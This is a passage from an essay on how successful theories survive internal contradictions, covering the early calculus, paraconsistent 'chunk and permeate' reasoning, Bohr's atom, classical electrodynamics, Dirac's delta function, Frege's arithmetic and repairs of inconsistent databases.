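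Historians disagree about what Leibniz meant when he called infinitesimals fictions. Arthur, in *Leibniz's syncategorematic infinitesimals*, argues that statements about infinitesimals are justified wholly by statements about finite quantities that can be made as small as we like. *Leibniz's syncategorematic infinitesimals II* defends a similar reading and traces it back to 1676. It opposes scholars who think the later Leibniz accepted infinitesimals as real elements of the mathematical continuum, smaller than any ordinary fraction. Katz, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2024), in *Leibniz on Bodies and Infinities*, offer another reading that separates his remarks on infinite divisibility in nature from his mathematics. Leibniz gave several justifications for the calculus. EMAN's *Justification of the Differential Calculus*, a commentary on his manuscripts, lists one based on a law of continuity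 and another that uses varying ratios of finite quantities. On any of these readings, he did not have to believe that a quantity both was and was not zero.

Some people at the time thought that the method did give wrong results. *The metaphysics of the calculus* describes a bitter debate in the Paris Academy of Sciences, from 1700 to 1706, in which a group of mathematicians criticised the new methods for their results as well as their lack of rigour. One of them, Michel Rolle, attacked both the foundations and the exactness of the calculus in an essay of 1703, according to EMAN's *Overview of Sentiment de Monsieur Leibnitz (1705)*. Joseph Saurin published a reply in 1705, and Pierre Varignon, another supporter of the calculus, appealed to Leibniz for help. The supporters eventually won. The dispute shows that the correctness of the results was less obvious then than it seems now, though not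 that any of them were wrong.

Reasoning with the infinitely small could go wrong. While reading the English mathematician John Wallis, Newton devised his own algebraic version of an older method that treats areas as made up of indivisible slices. It gave him a correct area for the parabola and an incorrect one for the hyperbola. Vickers can reply that this was not yet the calculus. But the calculus could also go wrong if someone dropped terms too early. To find how quickly the growth rate of x² changes, we take two successive steps of length o, subtract the first increase in x² from the second, and divide by o². The increases are 2xo + o² and 2xo + 3o², so the difference is 2o² and the answer is 2. If we had dropped the squares of o before subtracting, the answer would have been 0.

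For some inputs, the instructions also give no single answer. The formula √(x²) gives the size of x without its sign. At x = 0, increasing x by o changes the formula's value by √(o²). Dividing that change by o gives 1 if o is positive and −1 if o is negative. Neither result contains an o, so striking out the terms that contain o can't reconcile them.

Mathematicians of the time could fairly have said that the method was not meant for such formulas, but then whether it "never gave wrong results" depends partly on what we count as the method. Vickers's claim is provably true for polynomials, such as x² or 5x³ + x. When we expand (x + o)ⁿ, the first term is xⁿ, the second is nxⁿ⁻¹o, and every later term has a factor of o². Subtracting xⁿ leaves only terms that contain o, so we can divide by o exactly, and striking out the terms that still contain o leaves nxⁿ⁻¹. For a wider range of functions,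 the good record depended on both the instructions and the judgement of people who knew when to use them.

### Keeping the assumptions apart

Bryson Brown and Graham Priest look for the explanation in how users of the calculus reasoned. In *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004), they propose that these users split their inconsistent assumptions into separate chunks and let only certain results pass from one chunk to another.

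Benito Monsalvo (2017), in *Localism in Logic*, sets out the formal version. Each chunk i has a language, a set of axioms Aᵢ, and a logic. For each pair of chunks, a filter ρⱼᵢ lists the sentences that may pass from chunk j to chunk i. One chunk is the output chunk, where the final conclusions appear. The reasoning then goes in stages:

- Aᵢ(0) is the chunk's own set of axioms, Aᵢ.
- Tᵢ(n) contains everything that follows from Aᵢ(n) by the logic of chunk i.
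- Aᵢ(n + 1) contains Aᵢ(n) and, for every other chunk j, each sentence that is in both Tⱼ(n) and ρⱼᵢ.

A sentence is a conclusion of the structure if it is in T(n) for the output chunk at some stage n. Later versions let chunks have different logics and add a translation between the chunks' languages, but the calculus needs neither.

To find the rate of change of x², written D(x²), we need two chunks, each with classical logic. The source chunk contains ordinary algebra, the assumption that o ≠ 0, and the definition D(x²) = ((x + o)² − x²)/o. The target chunk, which is also the output chunk, contains ordinary algebra and the assumption that o = 0. The filter from source to target lets through only equations that give D(x²) as a polynomial in x and o, and nothing passes back. In the source chunk, we expand and divide to get D(x²) = 2x + o. This equation passes to the target chunk, where setting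 o = 0 gives D(x²) = 2x. The filter blocks the assumption that o ≠ 0, so we can't prove 1 = 2 in either chunk.

Brown and Priest also prove results about when each chunk stays consistent. With two chunks, where sentences pass only from the source to the target, the source chunk stays consistent if its own axioms are consistent. The target chunk stays consistent if and only if its axioms are consistent with all the sentences that the filter lets in. Both conditions hold here. Everything in the source chunk is true if we read o as 1 and D(x²) as 2x + 1. The target chunk's axioms are true if we read o as 0 and D(x²) as 2x. Every equation that the filter lets in is also true on this second reading, because the only polynomial that equals 2x + o for every x and every nonzero o is 2x + o itself.

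This works only if the filter is chosen carefully. The source chunk also proves that D(x²) = (2xo + o²)/o. If that equation reached the target chunk, where o is zero, its right-hand side would be zero, because it would be zero times whatever value we assign to 1/0. The target chunk would then prove that D(x²) is both 0 and 2x. Setting x to 3 would give 0 = 6, and by explosion the target chunk would prove every statement.

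Chunk and permeate is a convincing description of what people did. Berkeley had already complained that mathematicians always divided before they changed their supposition, which is the pattern the model predicts. It is less clear that the model justifies what they did. Benito Monsalvo stresses that the conclusions depend on the whole structure, including the filters, not just the premises. The same inconsistent premises would give other conclusions if we split them into chunks differently.

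Chris Mortensen raised this objection in a note to a paper on Dirac's delta function that he wrote with Benham and Priest. We normally believe a conclusion because we believe the premises that led to it. Chunk and permeate never requires us to believe all the premises together, so he thinks it is useful for finding results but does not prove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* makes the same point, and adds that an argument using all the premises together should eventually be found. In our example, the fact about polynomials that makes the filter safe justifies the answer, and someone who knew that fact would not need the contradictory assumptions.

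*Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus* (Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer, 2017) finds conceptual and technical faults in chunk and permeate as an account of reasoning that tolerates inconsistency. It proposes an adaptive logic, which applies certain rules only as long as no contradiction prevents it. In this version, a formula may pass between chunks on the assumption that it preserves consistency. This makes the filter less arbitrary, because nobody has to list the permitted sentences in advance. But consistency alone does not always determine which formula should pass. The target chunk could consistently accept either D(x²) = 2x + o or the equation that leads to D(x²) = 0, but not both, so we need some further reason to prefer the first.

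Heyninck and colleagues show that a reconstruction that keeps all the premises together, rather than dividing them into chunks, leads to triviality even in a paraconsistent logic with a weakened negation. The proof that 1 = 2 suggests why this approach is difficult. It needs only substitution and the rule that we can divide by anything that is not zero, and uses neither explosion nor disjunctive syllogism.

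McKubre-Jordens and Weber, in *Real Analysis in Paraconsistent Logic*, restrict that rule. To try to explain how the early calculus could be both inconsistent and useful, they rebuild part of the theory of the real numbers without disjunctive syllogism. In their system, one may divide by a number only after showing that the theory would be trivial if the number were zero. Showing that the number is not zero is not enough. This restriction blocks the proof that 1 = 2, but it also blocks step 3 of Newton's calculation if o = 0 is among the premises. Their work shows that a good deal of mathematics survives in a paraconsistent logic, but it does not reproduce the reasoning that puzzled Newton's readers.

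### Consistent theories of the same calculations

Later mathematicians found several ways to get 2x without contradiction. The standard one uses limits. When o is not zero, the quotient (2xo + o²)/o equals 2x + o, which differs from 2x by o. So we can bring the quotient as close to 2x as we like by making o small enough, without ever making o zero. For an error below one millionth, any nonzero o smaller than one millionth will do. The derivative is the number the quotient approaches, whether or not the quotient ever reaches it.

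The idea of limits was around long before it became the accepted foundation of calculus. The Mathematical Association of America's *Servois' 1814 Essay on the Principles of the Differential Calculus* notes that Colin Maclaurin discussed limits at length in 1742. In the 1750s, Jean le Rond d'Alembert called them the "true metaphysics of the differential calculus". Even so, *Ghosts of Departed Errors* (Boman, 2017) estimates that mathematicians took nearly two hundred years to develop a coherent foundation.

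In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals could have a consistent theory, which he called nonstandard analysis. He extended the real numbers to a larger system, the hyperreals, which contains numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its standard part. If x increases by a nonzero infinitesimal o, we can divide the change in x² by o and get 2x + o. This quotient doesn't equal 2x, but its standard part does, and Robinson defined the derivative as that standard part, so o never has to be both zero and nonzero. The Bar-Ilan page *George Berkeley* argues that Leibniz was doing something close to this, since he discarded the leftover term rather than setting it equal to zero.

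John Bell's smooth infinitesimal analysis, set out in *A Primer of Infinitesimal Analysis*, instead uses infinitesimals so small that their squares are zero. If d is one of these, then (x + d)² = x² + 2xd, because d² = 0. The theory has an axiom that, for any function f and number x, there is exactly one number a such that f(x + d) = f(x) + ad for every such d. That number is the derivative. For x² it is 2x, and we find it without dividing by d or discarding a leftover d at the end.

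Smooth infinitesimal analysis would be inconsistent in classical logic. If d were not zero, we could divide d² = 0 by d and get d = 0, a contradiction. So no d is different from zero, and in classical logic it follows that every d is zero. But if zero were the only d, every number a would satisfy f(x + d) = f(x) + ad, and the axiom requires that exactly one does. The theory therefore uses intuitionistic logic, in which refuting "d is not zero" does not prove "d is zero". It proves that these quantities are not all zero, although it can't prove that any particular one is different from zero. Intuitionistic logic keeps explosion, so the theory does not tolerate contradictions but stays consistent by using a weaker logic.

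The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a close parallel between Robinson's theory and chunk and permeate. Where Brown and Priest move to a chunk in which infinitesimals are zero, Robinson takes the standard part. The parallel does not show which of the two explains more. The encyclopedia also describes an inconsistent version of Robinson's theory in which derivatives, though not areas, are easier to calculate because one can discard higher-order infinitesimals.

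### Were the early users entitled to their results?

These theories explain why the old calculations came out right. They prove the same results from consistent premises, and they show that setting o to zero was safe because the expression left after the division still makes sense when o is zero. It is harder to say whether they also show that someone like Bernoulli was justified in believing his answers in 1691.

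Early users of calculus could not have appealed to the modern theories that justify it. In *Leibniz's Infinitesimals*, Katz and Sherry (2012) observe that Robinson's theory of hyperreals needs modern logic, which leads many historians to deny any real continuity with the seventeenth century, although Robinson identified with Leibniz's tradition. It is also hard to claim that early users had one of the modern theories dimly in mind, because limits, hyperreals and quantities whose squares are zero are quite different things, and the calculation of 2x as the derivative of x² fits all three. Newton is a partial exception, because his unpublished justification was close to the modern one based on limits.

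The others had evidence that the calculus worked. It gave the same subtangent for the parabola as Apollonius had found by geometry. Anyone could check a rate of change by trying small finite increases, as with 6.01 above. Newton and Leibniz had reached their methods separately. Vickers, in *Trusting incomprehensible metaphysics*, argues that logical rigour is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy results, and that people, especially physicists, often judge results on other grounds. He also quotes the physicist Oliver Heaviside, who saw no reason to refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion.

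Berkeley had anticipated this defence. He wrote that if mathematicians supported their principles by pointing to true conclusions, they would have to settle for induction and give up their claim to demonstration. He warned against disciples who "confound the usefulness of a Rule with the certainty of a Truth". He seems to be right about this, but the loss is smaller than he suggested, because good inductive evidence entitles someone to use an answer even if it does not entitle them to call it proved.

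So the later theories confirmed that the early users' evidence had not been misleading, which a user in 1691 could only hope. They did not make those users justified after the fact. A mathematician with a less fortunate method might have had a similar run of successes before meeting a case like Newton's hyperbola. The evidence was also much stronger for familiar curves than for anything unusual. A long record of correct tangents to parabolas is no help with √(x²) at zero, where the old instructions give both 1 and −1. The theory of limits settles the case, since the quotient approaches different numbers from the two sides and there is therefore no derivative.

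## Do other successful theories contain contradictions?

Calculus is one of several successful theories that critics have called inconsistent. The usual examples from physics are Niels Bohr's model of the atom, the classical theory of electric charges, and a function that Paul Dirac used in quantum mechanics. In mathematics, the clearest example is Gottlob Frege's system of logic, which everyone agrees is inconsistent.

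### Bohr's atom

By 1913 physicists had evidence that an atom has a small, positively charged nucleus with negatively charged electrons outside it. An electron circling the nucleus as a planet circles the Sun would always be changing direction, which counts as accelerating. According to classical electrodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of electricity, magnetism and light, an accelerating charge gives off light and loses energy. The electron in a hydrogen atom would therefore spiral into the nucleus in less than a billionth of a second.

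Bohr postulated that electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and that an electron gives off no light while it stays in one. Yet he calculated these orbits with classical mechanics. In a simplified form, the calculation goes like this:

1. The electrical attraction holds the electron in a circle, so e²/r² = mv²/r. Here e is the size of the electron's charge, m its mass, v its speed, and r the radius of the orbit.
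2. The only possible orbits are those in which mvr is a whole number n times h/2π, where h is Planck's constant.
3. From lines 1 and 2, the energy of the nth orbit is −2π²me⁴/h²n².
4. When the electron drops from orbit n to orbit k, the atom emits light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by h. This frequency is R(1/k² − 1/n²), where R = 2π²me⁴/h³.

When k = 2, line 4 is the formula that Johann Balmer found in 1885 by fitting numbers to the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Spectroscopists had measured R, the Rydberg constant expressed as a frequency, at 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ from the values of e, m and h then available, and the difference was within the uncertainty in those values.

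Bohr also explained some spectral lines that other scientists had attributed to hydrogen. He thought they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which makes R four times as large. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although it moves slightly as the electron goes round, and a helium nucleus moves less than a hydrogen nucleus because it is heavier. With this correction, he got 4.00163.

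Physicists avoided trouble by not applying the classical law of radiation to an electron in one of Bohr's orbits. They still used classical electrodynamics for light that had left the atom and for electrons outside atoms. In *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration*, Bueno (2017) argues that this makes the inconsistency only potential, since no contradiction follows once the old theory has a narrower domain. In *The slaying of the iMongers*, Muller (2014) sees a conflict between two theories, and adds that a new theory has to contradict the accepted one somewhere to succeed where the accepted one fails.

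The rule "accelerating charges radiate, except in Bohr's orbits" is consistent with Bohr's postulates, but in 1913 nobody could explain the exception. According to Vickers's *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, physicists who took the new postulates seriously came to regard classical electrodynamics as an approximation to a theory not yet found.

The later version of Bohr's theory contained a less famous contradiction that was much harder to find. Physicists had added Paul Ehrenfest's adiabatic principle, which implies that if conditions around an atom change slowly and smoothly enough, its possible orbits turn into other possible orbits. They had also adopted a rule that a certain quantum number is never zero, because an electron in that state would swing back and forth through the nucleus. In 1926 Wolfgang Pauli showed that the principle and the rule conflict. Newman (2014)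 reports in *Eliminating inconsistency in science* that the contradiction went unnoticed for almost a decade because deriving it took a long and complicated argument that nobody but Pauli attempted. Muller thinks physicists could easily have removed it by restricting Ehrenfest's principle to physically possible values. They never had to, because quantum mechanics replaced the theory at about the same time.

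### Charges and their own fields

Frisch (2004), in *Inconsistency in Classical Electrodynamics*, argues that the theory Bohr was departing from is itself inconsistent. In that theory, charges produce electric and magnetic fields according to Maxwell's equations, and fields push charges according to the Lorentz force law. Frisch shows that four assumptions in the standard treatment clash:

- There are separate charged particles that accelerate.
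- They produce fields according to Maxwell's equations.
- They move according to Newton's second law, and the only electromagnetic force on each comes from fields that other things produce.
- Energy is conserved.

Newton's law implies that a charged particle's kinetic energy increases by exactly the work that outside fields do on it. But Maxwell's equations imply that the particle radiates energy as it accelerates, so if energy is conserved, its kinetic energy must increase by less than that work.

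Physicists avoid the clash by calculating in two steps, treating a charge as only responding to fields in the first and only producing them in the second. To find the radiation from electrons circling in an accelerator, they first use the force law to work out the orbit, ignoring the radiation. They then put this orbit into Maxwell's equations to calculate the radiation.

The error is usually tiny. When a slow electron circles in a magnetic field of one tesla, somewhat weaker than the field in most hospital MRI scanners, the force law implies that its speed never changes. The standard formula for radiation implies that it loses about 14 trillionths of its kinetic energy on each turn. That loss is negligible for one turn, but the electron makes 28 billion turns a second, so it loses about a third of its energy in the first second.

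Gordon Belot and F. A. Muller replied in 2007 that Frisch had used the wrong force law, because the force on a charge should come from the total field, including the field the charge itself produces. On this reading, the charge's own field can slow it down as it radiates, and Frisch's contradiction does not arise. Muller finds it absurd to suppose that a charge could respond to only part of the field at its location. When textbooks set the force from a charge's own field to zero, he argues, they mean that it is approximately zero, so it can still be slightly more than zero.

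Muller is surely right about what physicists believe. But calling an effect negligible requires an estimate of its size, which is difficult to get from the corrected law. Frisch points out that physicists usually treat charges as points, and that the field around a point charge has infinite energy. So they cannot simply put the charge's own field into the force law and calculate the effect, although they can estimate it from the energy radiated, as in the example above. Vickers concludes that Belot and Muller describe the version of the theory that people had good reason to believe, while Frisch describes the version they use in about 99 per cent of the literature.

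Muller reports that Frisch weakened his claim in 2008, calling the inconsistency less important than he had thought and attributing it to particular models of accelerating charges rather than to the whole theory. Muller also cites Michael Kiessling's 1999 proof that classical electrodynamics can describe accelerating charges without violating energy conservation if the charges are spread out in space. The proof does not cover point charges.

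### Dirac's delta function

Dirac wanted a function, written δ(x), that is zero everywhere except at x = 0 but has a total area of 1 under its graph. By a standard theorem, an ordinary function that is zero except at a single point has a total area of zero, so treating δ as an ordinary function gives 0 = 1.

Dirac pictured δ as a very narrow, very tall spike. Its main use is to pick out the value of another function f at zero, by the rule that the area under f(x)δ(x) is f(0). For example, if f(x) = x² + 3 and we use a spike centred on zero, 0.01 wide and 100 high, in place of δ, the area under the product is 3.0000083, very close to f(0) = 3. A narrower, taller spike would bring the area closer to 3.

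Other calculations with the spike go wrong. If we square a spike of width w and height 1/w, its height becomes 1/w² and its area 1/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. So the area under δ² is not a number. Bueno quotes Dirac's warning that δ cannot be used generally like an ordinary function and must be confined to simple expressions "for which it is obvious that no inconsistency can arise".

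In practice this meant using δ only where someone would later calculate an area. Dirac gave no complete list of safe expressions, so his readers had to rely on the picture of the spike. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz supplied a consistent theory in which δ is a distribution. A distribution is a rule that takes a function f and returns a number, and δ returns f(0). The theory does not define a general product of two distributions, so it leaves the troublesome δ² undefined.

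### Frege's arithmetic

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone. In his system every concept has an extension, roughly the collection of things it applies to. His Basic Law V states that two concepts have the same extension if and only if they apply to exactly the same things. In 1902, while the second volume of Frege's main work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction.

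Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that does not apply to it", and let r be the extension of R.

1. Suppose R applies to r. Then r is the extension of some concept F that does not apply to r. Since F and R have the same extension, Basic Law V implies that they apply to the same things. So R does not apply to r, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So R does not apply to r. But then r is the extension of a concept that does not apply to it, namely R. That is what it takes for R to apply to r, so R does apply to r after all.

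Frege's logic was classical, so his inconsistent system proves every statement, which is why it suited Turing as an example. Frege proposed a repair, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that it leads to a contradiction if at least two different things exist.

Even so, most of Frege's work on arithmetic survived. He had used Basic Law V to derive what philosophers now call Hume's principle: the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs pair off one to one with the Gs. A waiter who sees one knife beside every plate knows that there are as many knives as plates without counting either. Frege's theorem is that the usual axioms for the whole numbers follow from Hume's principle in second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all things.

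The proof defines 0 as the number of things that are not identical to themselves. A number m comes next after n if taking one thing away from a collection of m things leaves n things. The whole numbers are the things that have every property that 0 has and that always passes from a number to the next. Mathematical induction follows directly from this definition. Two numbers with the same next number must be equal, because if we can pair off two collections, we can still pair off what remains after taking one thing from each. Every whole number has a next one, because there are n + 1 whole numbers from 0 to n. For example, there are three from 0 to 2, so the number 3 exists.

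Crispin Wright worked out this proof in detail in 1983. George Boolos later showed that Hume's principle is consistent with second-order logic if the standard second-order theory of the whole numbers is consistent. Frege had considered basing arithmetic on the principle, but he objected that it does not settle whether Julius Caesar is a number. He used Basic Law V to define numbers, but the theorems of arithmetic do not depend on that definition.

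### How scientists decide what to infer

Logicians found the consistent part of Frege's system by studying the proofs. Physicists often have to choose which results to trust without knowing of any consistent part of their theory. *A Paradox in Newtonian Gravitation Theory* (Norton, 1992) gives a simple example that shows how they choose.

Suppose matter fills infinite space evenly, and gravity obeys Newton's law. To find the total gravitational force on a small test object, we can divide the matter into a sphere with the object on its surface, surrounded by hollow shells that share the sphere's centre. Newton's law implies that the shells exert no force on anything inside them, so the whole force comes from the sphere and points to its centre. But if we choose a sphere with twice the radius, it has eight times the mass and its centre is twice as far away, so the force is twice as great. By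 choosing the size and position of the sphere, we can derive any force we like, in any direction.

Astronomers who noticed this took the force to be zero, rather than whatever they wanted, when the matter is at rest and looks the same from everywhere in every direction, because no direction is then special. In the 1930s Edward Milne and William McCrea studied an expanding Newtonian universe, in which the usual answer is not zero. Norton justifies that answer by starting with a finite ball of matter, where there is no contradiction, and letting it grow. He also points out that the answer matches the motions in Einstein's theory of gravity.

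In what Norton calls content-driven control, physicists use what they know about the subject to choose among the derivable conclusions. He sees no sign that they switch to a special logic. He defends the practice by supposing that a successful but inconsistent theory is close to a consistent one that would be equally successful. Even when nobody knows what that consistent theory is, physicists can argue about what it would imply. The argument is strongest where every plausible correction would give the same answer. For example, any theory of a static universe with no special place or direction would make the force zero, so physicists don't need to know which theory is right.

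Brown and Priest model the structure of this kind of reasoning with chunk and permeate, which they first applied to the calculus. Benham, Mortensen and Priest have used it to reconstruct Dirac's reasoning with δ, and Brown (2017), in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, reports that he and Priest have done the same for Bohr's hydrogen atom. The two-step calculation of radiation from an accelerator also fits the model well, since only the orbit passes from the first step to the second.

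Norton's objection to special logics has little force against this account, because the logic inside each chunk can be classical. Brown also admits that no formal rule determines the right way to divide the assumptions, so one has to look at which inferences the scientists made. Norton can then explain why they made those inferences and not others. In the accelerator, physicists can safely pass the orbit to the second step because the electron loses so little energy on each turn, which is a fact about electrons rather than logic. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible, since Norton explains how physicists know where to put the barriers that Brown and Priest describe.

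### How many cases are real?

Vickers doubts that the inventors of calculus believed a contradiction, and he approaches the cases from physics in the same way. He advises philosophers to stop asking whether a theory is inconsistent, because people use names like "classical electrodynamics" for different sets of statements. He suggests they instead list the exact statements that clash, then ask who believed them and what people used them for.

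In many cases, nobody believed all the contradictory claims. In 1882 Gustav Kirchhoff derived a very successful formula for the brightness of light beyond a hole in a screen. He assumed that the light in the hole is the same as it would be without the screen, and that there is no light immediately behind the solid part. Ten years later Henri Poincaré pointed out that the formula contradicts both assumptions. But as Vickers observes, Kirchhoff's assumptions describe an infinitely thin and perfectly opaque screen, which nobody thought existed. Scientists believed only that the assumptions were roughly true of real screens, and they ignored what the formula implied close to the screen.

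Vickers does accept that some cases are real. In a passage of his 2013 book that Bueno quotes, he lists the later Bohr theory and Newtonian cosmology as significant inconsistencies and, to a lesser extent, the early calculus and Kirchhoff's theory. Reviewers disagree about how many real cases the book contains. Bangu finds only two clear ones, Pauli's contradiction and Newtonian cosmology, whereas Brown (2015), in *Peter Vickers*, reads Vickers as concluding that none of the examples is real. Newman objects that Vickers draws only on physics and mathematics, which is not enough to show that inconsistency is rare in science as a whole.

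Brown's stronger objection is that Vickers concentrates on what scientists believed. A physicist can reason from assumptions without believing them, and still needs some way to avoid absurd conclusions. Vickers answers that scientists who know their assumptions are only approximately true do not trust everything that follows from them, and check each result against experiment and good sense. He adds that explosion has to go through a contradiction, and that scientists would stop when they reached one. But Turing's objection to Wittgenstein applies here too, since scientists could use both halves of a contradiction without noticing it, so checking results has to provide most of the protection.

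### Davey's argument

Kevin Davey argued in 2014 that science never really tolerates inconsistency. His target is the claim that a theory can be inconsistent and scientists can still be justified in believing it. Martínez-Ordaz (2017), in *Holism, Inconsistency Toleration and Inconsistencies between Theory and Observation*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A good scientific theory explains things, and each part of it contributes to some explanation.
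2. We can use a statement to explain something only if we are justified in believing it.
3. So a good theory is one that we are justified in believing as a whole.
4. The statements of an inconsistent theory cannot all be true, and by explosion they imply every prediction along with its opposite.
5. So once scientists discover the inconsistency, they are no longer justified in believing the whole theory.

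According to Davey, they then separate the well-confirmed part of the theory from the speculative part that causes the trouble, and continue to trust only the well-confirmed part. If they cannot separate the two, they have to give up the theory, so in either case what they trust is consistent.

Frege could have derived arithmetic from Hume's principle without Basic Law V, the axiom that made his system inconsistent. Norton's *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation* gives a similar example from physics. Early quantum theory treated the energy of certain vibrating charges both as continuous and as coming in fixed amounts. Norton found a part of the theory that avoids this conflict and still implies Max Planck's formula for the radiation from hot bodies.

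Martínez-Ordaz replies that scientists cannot always tell which part of a theory is wrong, because they test its statements together. A failed prediction does not show which of the many assumptions behind it is wrong. She also notes that scientists constantly explain things with simplified models they know to be false, which casts doubt on step 2.

Bohr's atom raises a further difficulty. When thinking about a free electron, physicists trusted the law that accelerating charges radiate, but they set it aside for an electron in an atom, so they did not simply trust some assumptions and reject others. Davey could say that they believed a restricted version of the law. That is plausible for Bohr's orbits, where the restriction is easy to state, but less so for Kirchhoff's formula, because there is no sharp point at which it stops being accurate enough.

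The deeper disagreement is about what it means to accept a theory. Frisch thinks that scientists who accept a theory are committed to its reliability for certain purposes, and need not believe everything it implies. If he is right, they can accept an inconsistent theory without believing a contradiction, and Davey's argument does not apply to them. A map with two slightly incompatible scales can still be reliable for someone who knows which scale to use where.

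### When a consistent theory explains the success

Most of these theories did turn out to have consistent replacements, which supports Davey's view. Quantum mechanics gives the same basic energy levels for hydrogen as Bohr's formula, without orbits. Schwartz's theory justifies Dirac's calculations, and Hume's principle gives Frege his arithmetic. In each case, the successful results follow from a consistent theory that the original author did not have. These cases show that people can reason well from contradictory assumptions before anyone has found consistent ones. They give no reason to think that the contradictions were true, or that the results depended on them.

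Brown warns against using the later theory to account for the earlier reasoning. Quantum mechanics explains why Bohr's answers for hydrogen were right, but it cannot explain how he avoided wrong ones in 1913, because he did not know it. He also could not have used it to see where his method would fail. When physicists extended the method to ordinary helium, which has two electrons, they could not get the right energy.

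A success that no consistent theory could explain would be much stronger evidence that good theories do not need to be consistent. Classical electrodynamics is the best candidate among these cases. Frisch argues that no consistent and otherwise unproblematic theory covers the same phenomena and includes the standard treatment as an approximation. Kiessling's proof weakens this claim, because very small charges that are not points would behave almost exactly like point charges in most experiments. Even if nobody had found a consistent alternative, that would be weak evidence that none exists. In 1920 nobody had found a consistent alternative to Bohr's model of the atom, but physicists developed quantum mechanics about five years later.

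## How do large programs and databases work when their parts disagree?

Physicists who calculate from contradictory assumptions can check each result against what they know about the subject. But a large program may answer thousands of questions an hour with nobody checking the answers, and usually no one person understands the whole program.

It isn't obvious that a program can contradict itself, because its instructions, like the steps of the early calculus, are neither true nor false. The computer carries them out whatever anyone believes about them. Suppose that under a shop's manual, delivery is free on orders of £50 or more, but the code makes it free only on orders over £50. A customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery. The program can run without resolving the disagreement between the manual and the code, and that disagreement doesn't cause it to charge her an arbitrary amount.

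Parts of a system can contradict each other when people treat them as statements. A manual may describe the code's behaviour incorrectly. Two rules may conflict over the same refund if one sends every refund above £100 to a manager and the other pays regular customers immediately. A stored record may also break a rule set by the database's designers, such as one salary per person. Explosion, in which a contradiction allows any statement to be proved, is a risk only for a program that draws conclusions from such statements by unrestricted classical proof.

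In *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic* (2008), the computer scientist Carl Hewitt describes large systems as having contradictions throughout their code, documentation and use cases (accounts of how people will use the system). Different groups maintain these, and when they negotiate a change to remove one conflict, they create others that nobody has located yet.

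Hewitt (2013) repeated the claim in *"Hidden" contradictions*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, during a discussion of Turing's falling bridges. He wrote that inconsistencies in software make bridges "fall down" with alarming regularity, and referred readers to a forum on computer risks. Chow (2013), replying under the same title, asked which case Hewitt had in mind, and what "inconsistency" meant if it was not just another word for "bug". Hewitt replied with a list of reasons for formalising inconsistencies, and Chow pointed out that this answered neither question.

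Hewitt does answer the second question in his earlier paper, where he writes that the economy relies on systems with tens of thousands of known inconsistencies, "often called 'bugs'". Counting bugs as inconsistencies makes the claim easy to believe, but it also weakens the connection with logic, because a bug can do harm without anybody reasoning from a contradiction. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter after software on the ground reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds that the specification called for. Navigators who relied on the specification therefore underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor of 4.45. The code contradicted the documentation, as in Hewitt's description, but the damage came from using false numbers, not from explosion.

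### Two salaries for one person

Databases give a clearer case, because their designers state the rules formally. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, by Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, uses this table:

| Name | Salary |
|---|---|
| V. Smith | 5,000 |
| V. Smith | 8,000 |
| P. Jones | 3,000 |
| M. Stone | 7,000 |

The database has a rule that each name has only one salary. The table contradicts this rule, but the software does not conclude that every statement is true, because it answers ordinary queries by looking up rows and does not try to prove things from the rule. If we ask whether Smith earns 3,000, it finds no such row and answers no. But if we ask for the total of all salaries, it adds up the four rows and gets 23,000, which is wrong whichever of Smith's salaries is correct.

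In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) proposed a way to decide which answers to trust when a database breaks its own rules. A repair is a database that obeys all the rules and is made by adding rows to the original or removing rows from it, where making only some of those changes would leave a rule broken. An answer is consistent if we get it from every repair.

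This example has two repairs, because we can delete either of Smith's rows. Deleting both would also satisfy the rule but would remove more than necessary.

| Question | If we keep 5,000 | If we keep 8,000 | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Jones earn? | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Does Smith earn 8,000? | No | Yes | None |
| Does Smith earn more than 4,000? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the total? | 15,000 | 18,000 | None |

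The third question shows why it helps to consider both repairs. A clerk who deleted every disputed entry from the table would no longer know that Smith earns more than 4,000.

The same idea applies to the hospital's patient record, which lists the patient as both allergic and not allergic to the standard drug. Deleting either entry makes the record consistent. The patient's blood type and the need for a blood sugar test follow from both of the resulting records, and "the blood type is not O" follows from neither. The instruction to use the other drug is lost because it follows only from the record that keeps the allergy. Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* describes a version in which the user can prefer one of two conflicting entries. A hospital that preferred to keep reports of allergies would get the instruction back, though it would be keeping the report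 out of caution, not because it had evidence that the report is true.

A consistent answer can still be false. If Smith earns 3,500, both of her rows are wrong, and so is the answer that she earns more than 4,000. The rule may also be wrong. If the company employs two people called V. Smith, the original table was correct, and every repair deletes a real employee's row. Wijsen points out that one could instead change the identifying value in one of the conflicting rows. In his example, there could then be either two suppliers or three. The choice of what counts as a minimal change therefore affects which answers survive, and logic alone does not determine that choice.

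### What the computation costs

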